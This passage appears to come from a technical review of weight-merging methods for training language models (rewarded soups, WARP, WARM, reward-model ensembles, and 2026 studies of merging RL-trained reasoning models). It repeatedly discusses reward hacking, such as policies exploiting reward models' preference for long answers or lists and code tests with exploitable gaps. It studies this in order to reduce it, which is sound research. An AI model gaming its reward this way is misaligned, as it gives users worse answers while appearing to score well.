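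Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which according to their formula keeps only a fifth of the preference training. It would be surprising if so little were enough to match the full model, especially since Zheng and colleagues improved results on the same benchmark with λ above 1. The recommendation would make more sense if 0.2 were the share of the starting model, so a developer should also test λ = 0.8.

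### Rewarded soups

People disagree about what makes a good answer, and a developer who trains on one combined reward has to settle the compromise in advance. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone that decision until after training:

1. Take one fine-tuned model and train a separate policy from it on each reward.
2. Average the finished policies: θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, where the shares w add up to 1.
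3. Try different shares on validation prompts and keep the ones that best suit the user.

This is a sibling merge. The conventional alternative is to train a new policy for each weighting of the rewards. With two rewards and 11 weightings, a developer would need 11 training runs, while averaging requires only two.

The best soup is optimal in a simple case where each reward falls with the square of the distance from its best weights. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the rewards are −(θ − 0.28)² and −3(θ − 0.20)². Training on the first reward gives θ = 0.28, and training on the second gives θ = 0.20. A user who values the rewards equally wants to maximize their sum, which peaks at θ = 0.22, a soup of 25% the first policy and 75% the second. These shares differ from the user's 50–50 preference because the second reward is more sensitive to changes in the weight, so it makes sense to test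 different shares instead of copying them from the preference.

Rame and colleagues had to test real networks by experiment. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with LoRA and PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. For news summarization, they trained one policy on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy. The soups scored above the straight line between the two policies' scores, and their curve passed through the result of training on the average of the two rewards.

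They compared whole curves by measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for the separately trained policies. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the soups and 1.186 for the separate policies. The soups therefore did about as well with far less training. The soups also worked for captioning images, where an average of five policies gave the best balance of five rewards.

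Some of the other language tests were less demanding. In the test on assistant answers, every reward model judged whether the answer was adequate, so the rewards probably didn't conflict much. The theory also assumes that the user's wishes are a weighted sum of the rewards. "Be as helpful as possible, but never explain how to build a bomb" doesn't fit that assumption, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for explaining how to build a bomb.

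### WARP

The lead author of the soups work went on to develop WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) at Google DeepMind. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use averaging at three points in RLHF and then repeat the process:

1. Train two or more policies from the same starting model, each with a moving average of its own weights as the anchor for the KL penalty.
2. Merge the policies by applying SLERP to their task vectors.
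3. Interpolate from the merged policy back towards the starting model.
4. Start the next round from a point on that line, usually λ = 0.3.

The anchor in the first step changes after every training step:

θ_anchor ← 0.99 θ_anchor + 0.01 θ_policy

After 100 steps, the starting model makes up 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the anchor. After 1,000 steps, it makes up less than 0.01%. By then, the anchor is a blend of recent versions of the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but hardly limits how far it can move from the starting model.

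Ramé and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B. Without a penalty, the policy reached a KL of 200 within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62, on a scale where only differences matter. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the reward to about −0.46. The moving anchor gave a higher reward than either fixed-anchor run, and its reward was at least as high at any given KL.

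The second step uses SLERP, which barely differs from linear interpolation when applied to the full weights of related models. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for their policies. Task vectors are different. Those of separate runs were almost at right angles, even though the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. For two task vectors of equal length, δ₁ and δ₂, the midpoints are

- Linear: θ_start + 0.5 δ₁ + 0.5 δ₂
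- SLERP: θ_start + 0.71 δ₁ + 0.71 δ₂

The linear merge is only 71% as far from the starting point as either policy, while the SLERP merge is just as far as they are. In the experiments, linear merges mainly lowered KL. SLERP merges had a higher reward than either policy, at a slightly higher KL.

The reward may be higher because each task vector combines a small change that both runs learned with a larger one specific to its own run. Averaging keeps the shared change at full size and shrinks the rest. SLERP then stretches the result back to the task vectors' original length, which makes the shared change up to 41% stronger. At the midpoint, SLERP is therefore much like extending the linear merge past λ = 1.

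Interpolating back gives a range of models with different balances of reward and KL. The range improved as the number of merged policies rose from two to five. For starting the second round, λ = 0.5 did better than 0.3 at high KL but worse when KL was below about 65.

Ramé and colleagues also compared the policies' answers with those of Mistral and Mixtral, two open models. An answer that was slightly better, better or much better scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, and worse answers lost the same amounts. The number of training steps is the total across all policies and rounds up to that point.

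| Policy | Training steps | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, moving anchor | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and there was none after the third. No individual policy was trained for 18,000 steps as a comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the first-round gain came from merging and how much from the extra training.

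WARP's models also scored well on standard tests. On GSM8K, the third-round model got 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. This comparison is weak evidence for WARP, because the two models were developed separately and their training may have differed in more than the merging.

Merging didn't stop the policies from exploiting the reward model's preference for long answers. Answers got longer as KL rose, and third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round policies at the same KL. Ramé and colleagues trained another policy with a penalty of 0.0005 times the answer's length and merged it with one trained without the penalty, in effect making a rewarded soup with brevity as one of the rewards. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and balanced reward and KL better.

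More recent work on reasoning uses parts of both methods. Reinforcement learning started from a merged model for CompassMax-V3-Thinking and in some of Dang and colleagues' experiments, as it does in WARP from the second round on. The interpolation between two policies in *Correctness vs Efficiency* is a rewarded soup. None of this work tests the whole WARP loop on a reasoning model.

### Interpolating back or stopping early

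A developer worried about over-optimization could also stop training sooner. Early stopping and interpolation both give a model somewhere between the start and the end of a run. If the weights moved in a straight line during training, the two methods would give the same models, so any advantage of interpolation has to come from bends in the path.

Suppose training changes a policy in two ways, by amounts a and b, with a reward of a + b and a KL of a² + b². Training first raises a from 0 to 1, then b. In the last column, b is a trick that raises the reward model's score but makes the answers worse, so the true quality is a − b.

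| Model | a | b | Reward | KL | True quality if b is a trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the same reward, interpolation has half the KL of early stopping, so it looks much better on a plot of reward against KL. This advantage is real if b is a useful change, but if b is a trick, the early checkpoint is the better model even though it looks worse on the plot.

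Ramé and colleagues offer a proof that interpolation gives a good trade-off under two assumptions. The first is that the merged policy behaves like a mixture of the two models' predictions, which makes its KL at most λ times the trained policy's KL. The second is that its reward is at least the weighted average of its parents' rewards, which they observed in their experiments. Under these assumptions, the interpolated models lie on or above a straight line between the start and the end of training on the plot. But checkpoints from an ordinary run can also lie above that line, so the proof doesn't show that interpolation beats early stopping.

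Their experiments are more relevant. After merging two policies, the interpolated models had a higher reward at the same KL than the checkpoints of either run. Training for longer and then interpolating further back also beat shorter training, even at low KL. With a single policy, though, the gain was much smaller. Averaging four checkpoints from the same run before interpolating didn't help. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from merging separate runs.

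All of these results were measured with the same reward model that was used to train the policies. Ramé and colleagues had no stronger reward model for an independent check, because they had trained with the largest one available. The growing length of the answers suggests that at least some of the later changes raised the reward without improving the answers.

The comparison by Lin and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because scores for translation and reading comprehension don't depend on a reward model. Interpolation beat nearly all the other remedies they tested, which included early stopping. Dang and colleagues also got encouraging results from merging early and late checkpoints, but those checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward to exploit.

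The cleanest test would use one RLHF run with many saved checkpoints. For each checkpoint, researchers would find the interpolated model with the same KL divergence and ask people whether they prefer its answers or the checkpoint's.

### When a program gives the reward

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program, and developers often drop the KL penalty too. A reward model may become unreliable on answers unlike the ones it learned from, but a program that compares an answer with a known solution works equally well however far the policy has moved. A high KL is therefore a much weaker warning sign in RLVR than in RLHF, although tests for code can still have gaps that a policy exploits.

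KL is also harder to compare across models that write long chains of thought. An average of 0.01 per token over 20,000 tokens adds up to 200, the level at which Ramé and colleagues stopped their runs. Plotting accuracy directly against the qualities that the program doesn't score, such as brevity, refusals and calibration, makes more sense.

Without a KL penalty, WARP's moving anchor has no role. The other steps can still be used, but nothing in the reward keeps the separate policies near their shared starting point. If they end up further apart, the approximation behind merging becomes less reliable.

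The assumption that a merged policy earns at least the weighted average of its parents' rewards may also fail. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' results for the 4B Qwen3 pair, the merged model's AIME score at λ = 0.4 was about four points below a straight line between the parents' scores, and at λ = 0.6 it was about four points above the line. These parents may be siblings, and they use different answer formats, so merging an RLVR model with its own starting point could behave better. Even so, WARP's usual λ = 0.3 would be a risky default for a reasoning model.

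Interpolating back may also improve less on early stopping, because the weights seem to move along a nearly straight line during RLVR. It would still let a developer choose the stopping point after training without having saved every checkpoint. Merging separate runs, such as policies trained with different rewards or specialists in different subjects, has more potential.

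## Averaging reward models before training the policy

Interpolating a policy back towards its starting model shrinks useful changes along with tricks that exploit the reward. Correcting the reward before training could avoid this, because training doesn't reinforce a trick that earns no reward. But this can't repair a finished model. The developer has to train the reward models first and then use them for a full run of reinforcement learning.

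### How errors in the reward reach the policy

A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to predict which answer of a pair people chose:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Every score contains some error. Errors that average out to zero do little harm when the answers are a random sample, but reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive, so the search selects for both.

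*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes a simple search that samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors have variance v and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. With v = 1 and K = 64, this bound is 2.9 points, even though the average error over all answers is zero.

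*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reward model's errors mainly to distribution shift and label noise. Distribution shift occurs when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model is unreliable on these new answers. As for label noise, the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and tired raters may judge answers by features such as length, bullet points or politeness.

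### Merging the reward models

WARM (weight averaged reward models) applies a sibling merge to the reward models, whereas WARP averages policies. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers and save several checkpoints.
2. Add an output layer that produces a score, and train only that layer at first. Every reward model starts with this same layer.
3. Train M reward models on the same preference data. Vary the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout (how often training switches units off at random) and the checkpoint each model starts from.
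4. Average the weights of the M models equally.
5. Train the policy with the merged model as its reward.

The reward models have to be similar enough to merge but still make different mistakes. Averaging two checkpoints from one training run helped less than averaging checkpoints from separate runs.

The first-order argument also supports using WARM under distribution shift. The merged model's score is approximately the average of the separate models' scores, so errors specific to one run partly cancel. Ramé and colleagues tested this on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, written by different models from those that wrote the training summaries. Merging two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores. Both methods were more accurate than the individual models, but by less than a percentage point.

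The argument about label noise concerns a difference between averaging reward models' scores and averaging their weights. Suppose a reward model needs two layers to use a feature of an answer, one to detect it and one to give it a weight in the score. Each training run learns the feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights leaves a fraction p of the connection in each layer, and these fractions multiply, so the strength is p².

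A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength in both the ensemble and the merge. With very many models, a feature that a fifth of the runs learn, perhaps by memorizing mislabelled pairs, has a strength of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merge. In the same simplified setting, the expected strength in a merge of M models is p² + p(1 − p)/M, where p is the fraction of runs that learn the feature. For p = 0.2, this is 0.12 with two models and about 0.07 with six. The merge also weakens useful features that few runs learn, and it does not weaken bad features that all of them learn.

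To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. Merged reward models reproduced the swapped labels less often than score ensembles did. As expected, the merged models were slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs and slightly better on new summaries.

### What WARM did for the policy

The main experiments used PaLM-L, a large Google model, instead of human raters to label the preference data and judge the finished policies. The policies and reward models were much smaller PaLM models. A separate reward model, not used in training, provided a control score.

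When a single reward model guided training, the control score rose and then collapsed. Merging reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on a merge of six reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A merge of ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty, so the policy could move further from its starting model before the reward became misleading.

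The 79.4% result is good evidence that merging brought the policy closer to PaLM-L's preferences. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because a policy that learned biases from PaLM-L's labels would also score higher when PaLM-L judged it. The test also covers only summarization.

The figure also does not show that WARM beats a score ensemble of the same size. Ramé and colleagues tested only ensembles of two models, to limit compute. WARM with two models did better than these ensembles, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several summaries, but they did not compare the methods with six models each.

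### Averaging scores instead of weights

The two methods take the same compute to train, but an ensemble takes more memory and compute to run. A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. An ensemble of four takes 56 GB and scores every answer four times throughout reinforcement learning, while a merge of four still takes 14 GB and scores each answer once. Some ensembles need less memory because their members share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separate LoRA corrections resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers.

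In return for the cost, an ensemble shows how much its members disagree. Suppose four reward models all give one answer a score of 1, and give another answer 2, 2, 2 and −2:

| Rule | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1 | Scores 2, 2, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | −0.73 |
| Minimum | 1 | −2 |

A merged model approximates the mean, so it can't distinguish the two answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive rules of this kind from a single formula:

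effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). At β = 1, the disputed answer gets −0.67.

Cautious rules also need the scores to be on a common scale. As Liu and colleagues point out, preference pairs determine only the differences between scores, so one model might give two answers 5 and 4 while another gives them 105 and 104. The minimum would then always come from the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. They found only small differences between the rules, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it, so losing the disagreement between models may hurt a merge less than the table suggests.

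*Merge and Guide* (2025) independently supports treating a merge as an ensemble that takes less compute. It compares the two using value models, which estimate the eventual reward while an answer is still being written. On one pair of goals, merging the models gave nearly the same results as combining their predictions. One merge did better than the ensemble on a second pair, and another did slightly worse on a third.

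*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) describes merges meant to carry preferences learned from text into a reward model that also takes images as input. Averaging scores can't do this, because a text-only reward model in the ensemble couldn't process the images. But an ensemble can combine reward models with different architectures or separate pretraining, while WARM requires reward models that start from the same pretrained model. This restriction matters because related models have errors in common.

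### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose M reward models have errors of variance σ², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With four models and ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/4, so the typical error halves. With ρ = 0.9, the variance is σ²(0.9 + 0.1/4) = 0.925σ², and the typical error falls by less than 4%. Adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.9σ². By Afrin and Shihab's measure, four such models are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.08, independent ones. In the earlier search over 64 answers, four independent models would lower the bound on the winner's overstatement from 2.9 points to 1.4, but four models with ρ = 0.9 would lower it only to 2.8.

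The formula is exact for averaged scores but only approximate for averaged weights. The p² argument suggests that merging weights may remove more of the error specific to single runs than averaging scores does. It gives no reason to expect this for errors that every run makes.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much shared pretraining limits the benefit. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. Each 3B reward model then picked the best of 64 summaries. By its own scores, its picks were 2.21 points better than an average summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. Scores from models that share pretraining therefore correct only about half of the overestimate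 measured with models from other runs.

The next table compares ensembles that average the scores of five reward models. The last two columns come from reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty tested. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

| Reward used for summaries | Best of 64, 3B: win rate over the starting model | RLHF, 770M: reward | RLHF, 3B: reward |
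|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Ensemble, one pretraining | 87.3% | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Ensemble, five pretrainings | 90.0% | 2.04 | 2.37 |

Separate pretraining helped a lot at 770M but made almost no difference to the 3B models in reinforcement learning, so WARM's need for shared pretraining may not always hurt results. But the judge may have missed some of the hacking because of its shared training data, since a PaLM 2 model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more of it.

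Even the ensembles with separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but roughly 50% were after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded the same habits. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for WARM, because the merged reward model will probably rely mostly on length if each of the original models does.

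### Looking for errors that averaging misses

Some newer methods use disagreement during training instead of averaging it out. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward where ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary widely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty into policy training and estimates it with ensembles or prompts.

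There is little evidence about reasoning models specifically. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which studies them, describes a policy that maximizes an ensemble's average score by finding answers that some members, but not all, score too highly. For example, if three models correctly score a bad answer at 0 and the fourth gives it 4, the average is 1 and training still reinforces the answer. Comparing the four scores would reveal the error, but a merged reward model gives only one score.

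Disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they all share. With four models and ρ = 0.9, the average squared gap between a model's error and the group's mean error is only 0.075σ², although the mean error has a variance of 0.925σ². Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as those accurate models would give if long answers really were one point better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

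Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for a different warning sign. Their reward model compresses each answer into a small set of internal features, and training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward lay far from the starting model's answers in this feature space. Penalizing that distance could discourage a trick that every ensemble member rewards, but it could also discourage good answers that are unlike the starting model's. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's judgement, because GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacking.

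### When a program gives the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves much less to average. A program that compares an answer with a known solution has no trained weights, and four copies of it give the same result. This is the case ρ = 1, where the variance stays at σ² for any M.

Combining different test programs can still help. Suppose 10% of incorrect code passes each of two sets of tests. Requiring code to pass both would cut this to 1% if the sets miss faults independently, but would leave it at 10% if they miss the same ones. This is like taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores, which is also limited by correlated errors.

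The bigger obstacle is that the reward leaves out brevity, refusals and calibration, and averaging can't add a missing term. A developer could train reward models for refusals or brevity, and WARM could then make that part of the reward more reliable. WARM could also help in pipelines such as Qwen3's, which already include a learned reward.

Otherwise, only the policies are left to average. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) varies this for agents that process images and text by using a merged checkpoint as a teacher during training. This could provide guidance on intermediate steps, which grading only the final answer doesn't, without the human annotation that a step-level reward model requires.

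Developers can also use verifiers to check learned reward models. On mathematics problems, they can compare an ensemble's scores with the verifier's results to find errors that all the ensemble's members share. This comparison covers only what the verifier can check, so it wouldn't reveal a shared mistake about which requests to refuse.

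## When reasoning gains survive a merge and when they do not

Merging reasoning policies helps only if the reasoning they learned survives. Four studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether it does. Two found that models trained with reinforcement learning merge better than fine-tuned ones, while the other two found that ordinary merges damage models trained with reinforcement learning.

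### Small losses after pairwise merges

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: mathematics, code, following instructions, ranking documents, and a logic puzzle about who is lying. They trained one set with SFT and another with GRPO, then merged pairs of specialists within each set. Each merged score below is an average over a specialist's four pairings.

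| Task | SFT specialist | SFT, plain average | RL specialist | RL, plain average | RL, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9% | 52.0% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Code | 60.5% | 56.0% | 65.6% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Instructions | 63.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Puzzles | 86.2% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37.8% | 64.6% |
| Ranking | 52.8% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 54.4% | 53.1% |

The RL specialists lost 17% of their average score under plain averaging and 7% to 8% under task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Ren and colleagues report SFT losses of 18% to 22%, but they use an average of 61.5% for the SFT specialists, whose five scores actually average 65.1%. With the correct average, the losses are 22% to 26%. Specialists trained with PPO or a third algorithm, REINFORCE++, also lost much less than the SFT specialists on the three tasks where the team tried these algorithms.

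One reason is that RL changed the specialists' weights less than SFT did. In mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after RL. RL updates shrink as the model improves, which is what the paper's title refers to. Once a model solves a problem every time, its attempts all earn the same reward and the problem stops changing the weights. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the average size of the advantage is at most √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 50% and 0.22 at p = 95%. SFT keeps adjusting the weights towards the given answers however well the model already does. But the SFT runs also used five times the learning rate, which explains some of the gap.

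The two sets of specialists also started from different models. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instructions, and all the RL specialists started from that fine-tuned model. A merge could therefore do well on those three tasks even if it lost everything reinforcement learning had added, and there are no scores for the shared starting model to rule this out.

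Puzzles are a better test because the shared fine-tuning didn't include them. The RL merges lost a lot on them, and the loss depended on how much of each task vector the method kept. Plain averaging, which halves the task vectors, scored 37.8%. Task arithmetic kept 70% of each and scored 60.7%. TIES, which can keep a change at full size when only one parent made it, scored 64.6%.

### Merging four specialists at once

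Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, started from two models that already reason, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B version. At each size, they trained specialists in mathematics, science, logic and code, one set with RL and another with SFT, then merged the four in each set. With either averaged or summed task vectors, the RL merges kept 93% to 95% of the specialists' scores. The SFT merges kept about two thirds and did worse than the starting model.

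The RL percentages make the merges look better than they are, because the starting model already had most of the specialists' score. At 7B, the starting model averaged 56.6% across six tests, the specialists averaged 63.1% on their own subjects, and merging the four by plain averaging produced a model that scored 59.1%. The merged model therefore reached 94% of the specialists' score but kept only 39% of their gain over the starting model.

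Kejian Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and RL to a cancellation in GRPO, where the advantages in a group of answers to one problem add up to zero. Suppose that, for a particular weight, the gradients of two answers are 5.1 and 4.9. SFT on both would push the weight by their average, 5. If the answers have advantages of +1 and −1, GRPO pushes it by (5.1 − 4.9) / 2 = 0.1. This cancels the large part that the gradients share, which is the part most likely to clash with training on another subject.

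The finished RL task vectors were almost exactly at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities around 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for SFT. Two random vectors with 1.5 billion entries would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, so the RL task vectors were about as unrelated as random ones. However, the paper's proof covers only single gradients, and small or unrelated changes can still add up to a worse model.

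Some RL specialists interfered with each other. When merged, a fifth specialist, trained on games such as Sudoku and mazes, lost 6% and the mathematics specialist lost 4%. Merging the games specialist with the code specialist caused similar losses. Kejian Zhu and colleagues suggest checking for such clashes in advance by plotting the gradients for two tasks in two dimensions and judging by eye whether they overlap. They present this as a preliminary test.

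### Signal dilution

In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to averaging itself. They merged three agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning: one for coding, one for calling software tools and one for answering questions about very long documents.

Training changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's, counting only changes larger than 0.00001. Many of these changes were unique to one agent, including 40.8% of the tool agent's changes and 47.5% of the memory agent's.

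If one of the three agents changes a weight by 0.03 and the other two leave it alone, averaging the agents moves the merged weight by only 0.01. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. Adding the task vectors moves the weight by the full 0.03. But if all three agents had changed the weight by 0.03, averaging would correctly move it by 0.03, while adding would move it by 0.09. Dilution is much smaller in a two-parent ancestor merge at λ = 0.8, where the weight moves by 0.024.

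Yuan and colleagues tested whether dilution matters by adding only an agent's unique changes to the starting model. This improved the agent's own domain and barely affected the others. The same changes helped much less when scaled down to a third of their size.

Their remedy, reinforced agent merging (RAM), treats unique and shared changes differently:

1. Mark every weight that each agent changed by more than 0.00001.
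2. If two or more agents changed a weight, average their changes and ignore the agents that left it alone.
3. If only one agent changed it, keep the change at full size.

A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes to make up for what averaging takes from the shared ones. If ρ is an agent's number of shared changes divided by its number of unique ones, the factor is

1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2)

Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes are unique, so its ρ is about 15 and the cap of 2 applies. Its unique changes are multiplied by 1.2, so a change of 0.03 becomes 0.036. The memory agent's unique changes are multiplied by 1.11.

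The next table averages the four tests in each domain. The specialist row gives each agent's score in its own domain.

| Model | Coding | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Specialist | 40.7% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1% | 61.6% | 71.1% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| RAM | 41.9% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| RAM+ | 42.8% | 77.1% | 79.7% |

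Dilution fits the tool results well. Task arithmetic kept 35% of the tool agent's gain, about what you would expect if merging shrank each agent's changes to a third. Dilution fits the coding results less well, because the merge lost none of the coding gain. The memory agent codes as well as the coding agent, so two of the three parents contributed that gain.

RAM improves on task arithmetic, but DARE came within 1.5 points of RAM on average. The claim that RAM+ beats the specialists is less secure. Yuan and colleagues compared five enlargement strengths on the same tests, and the default of 0.1 did best. Most of RAM+'s lead over the tool agent comes from one test where, judging by the scores, RAM+ solved 17 of 24 problems and the tool agent solved 14.

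### Merges that score below their starting model

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report the worst results. They merged published RLVR models in pairs, and in most pairs both parents had trained on mathematics. Dilution shouldn't hurt such a pair much. Each parent contributes half of its gain to the same skill, so by the first-order argument the merge should score about the average of its parents. These are the results on MATH, the collection of competition problems behind MATH500:

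| Parents | Starting model | Parents' scores | Plain average | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: DeepScaleR, RLinf-math | 33.9% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| 1.5B: DeepScaleR, E1-Math | 33.9% | 52.8%, 63.0% | 47.3% | 59.3% |
| 1.5B: RLinf-math, E1-Math | 33.9% | 67.5%, 63.0% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
| 7B: MATH-RL, Oat-Zero | 71.5% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| 7B: MATH-RL, GPG | 71.5% | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
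| 7B: Oat-Zero, GPG | 71.5% | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% | 68.6% |

At 1.5B, plain averaging kept about half of the parents' average gain. WARM's argument about rare features may explain this. If a skill depends on two successive layers, halving the changes in both leaves a quarter of the effect, so two parents that learned the skill through separate weights would together contribute half. This matches the figures, but three pairs are too few to confirm it, and the first two have identical plain-average scores on both mathematics tests, which looks like a copying mistake.

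The 7B merges did worse than the model both parents started from. Diluting a gain can't cause this, because even complete dilution only brings back the starting model. Song and Zheng's survey uses the term merging collapse for severe failures after merging. The 7B results are a moderate case, and the TIES and DARE merges that scored under 1% on school problems in the ReasonAny tests are an extreme one.

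Chenrui Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to independent RL runs finding separate "shortcuts" through the weights. As evidence, they plotted the internal activations of two 1.5B parents and their merge in two dimensions. The merged RL model fell outside the dense regions, while a merge of SFT models stayed inside one. This is suggestive at best, since the plot covers one layer of a few models and doesn't measure whether the models' answers are right.

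Their repair, sensitivity-aware resolving merging (SAR-Merging), works on task vectors:

1. Where the parents change a weight in the same direction, or only one changes it, add the changes.
2. Where they change it in opposite directions, keep the change from the parent whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. Sensitivity is the Fisher information on a small set of problems.
3. Among the changes unique to one parent, take the smaller half, drop 20% at random and divide the rest by 0.8.
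4. Multiply the result by one coefficient and add it to the starting model.

If one parent changes a weight by +0.03 and the other by −0.02, plain averaging moves it by 0.005. SAR-Merging moves it by either 0.03 or −0.02 before applying the final coefficient. The most important step is choosing by sensitivity. Without it, the first 7B pair's score on MATH falls from 70.8% to 63.5%, close to the score from plain averaging.

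SAR-Merging beat plain averaging by 5 to 12 points on MATH. But all three 7B merges scored below the starting model, while every 7B parent scored above it. A developer who wanted a 7B model for these problems would do better to use an unmerged parent. On GSM8K, SAR-Merging beat the starting model for two of the three 7B pairs but never matched the better parent's score.

### Doubts about the scores

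Some of the losses in *Sparsity Curse* may be failures to finish an answer or write it in a readable form. Chenrui Wu and colleagues measured R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at 33.9% on MATH, while Kejian Zhu and colleagues measured it at 82.0% on MATH500. Both sets of problems come from the same collection, so a limit on answer length or trouble reading the final answer probably explains most of the gap. In that case, if reinforcement learning taught a model to finish sooner, the scores would overstate its benefit, and a merged model that lost this habit would seem to have lost its reasoning.

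The coding specialist scored 57.3% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K. That low score is hard to believe. The SFT comparison has a suspiciously high score instead. Averaging two 7B models that scored 86.8% and 86.2% on GSM8K produced one that scored 94.2%. Averaging may have improved the reasoning, but it may also have made the answers easier for the scoring program to read.

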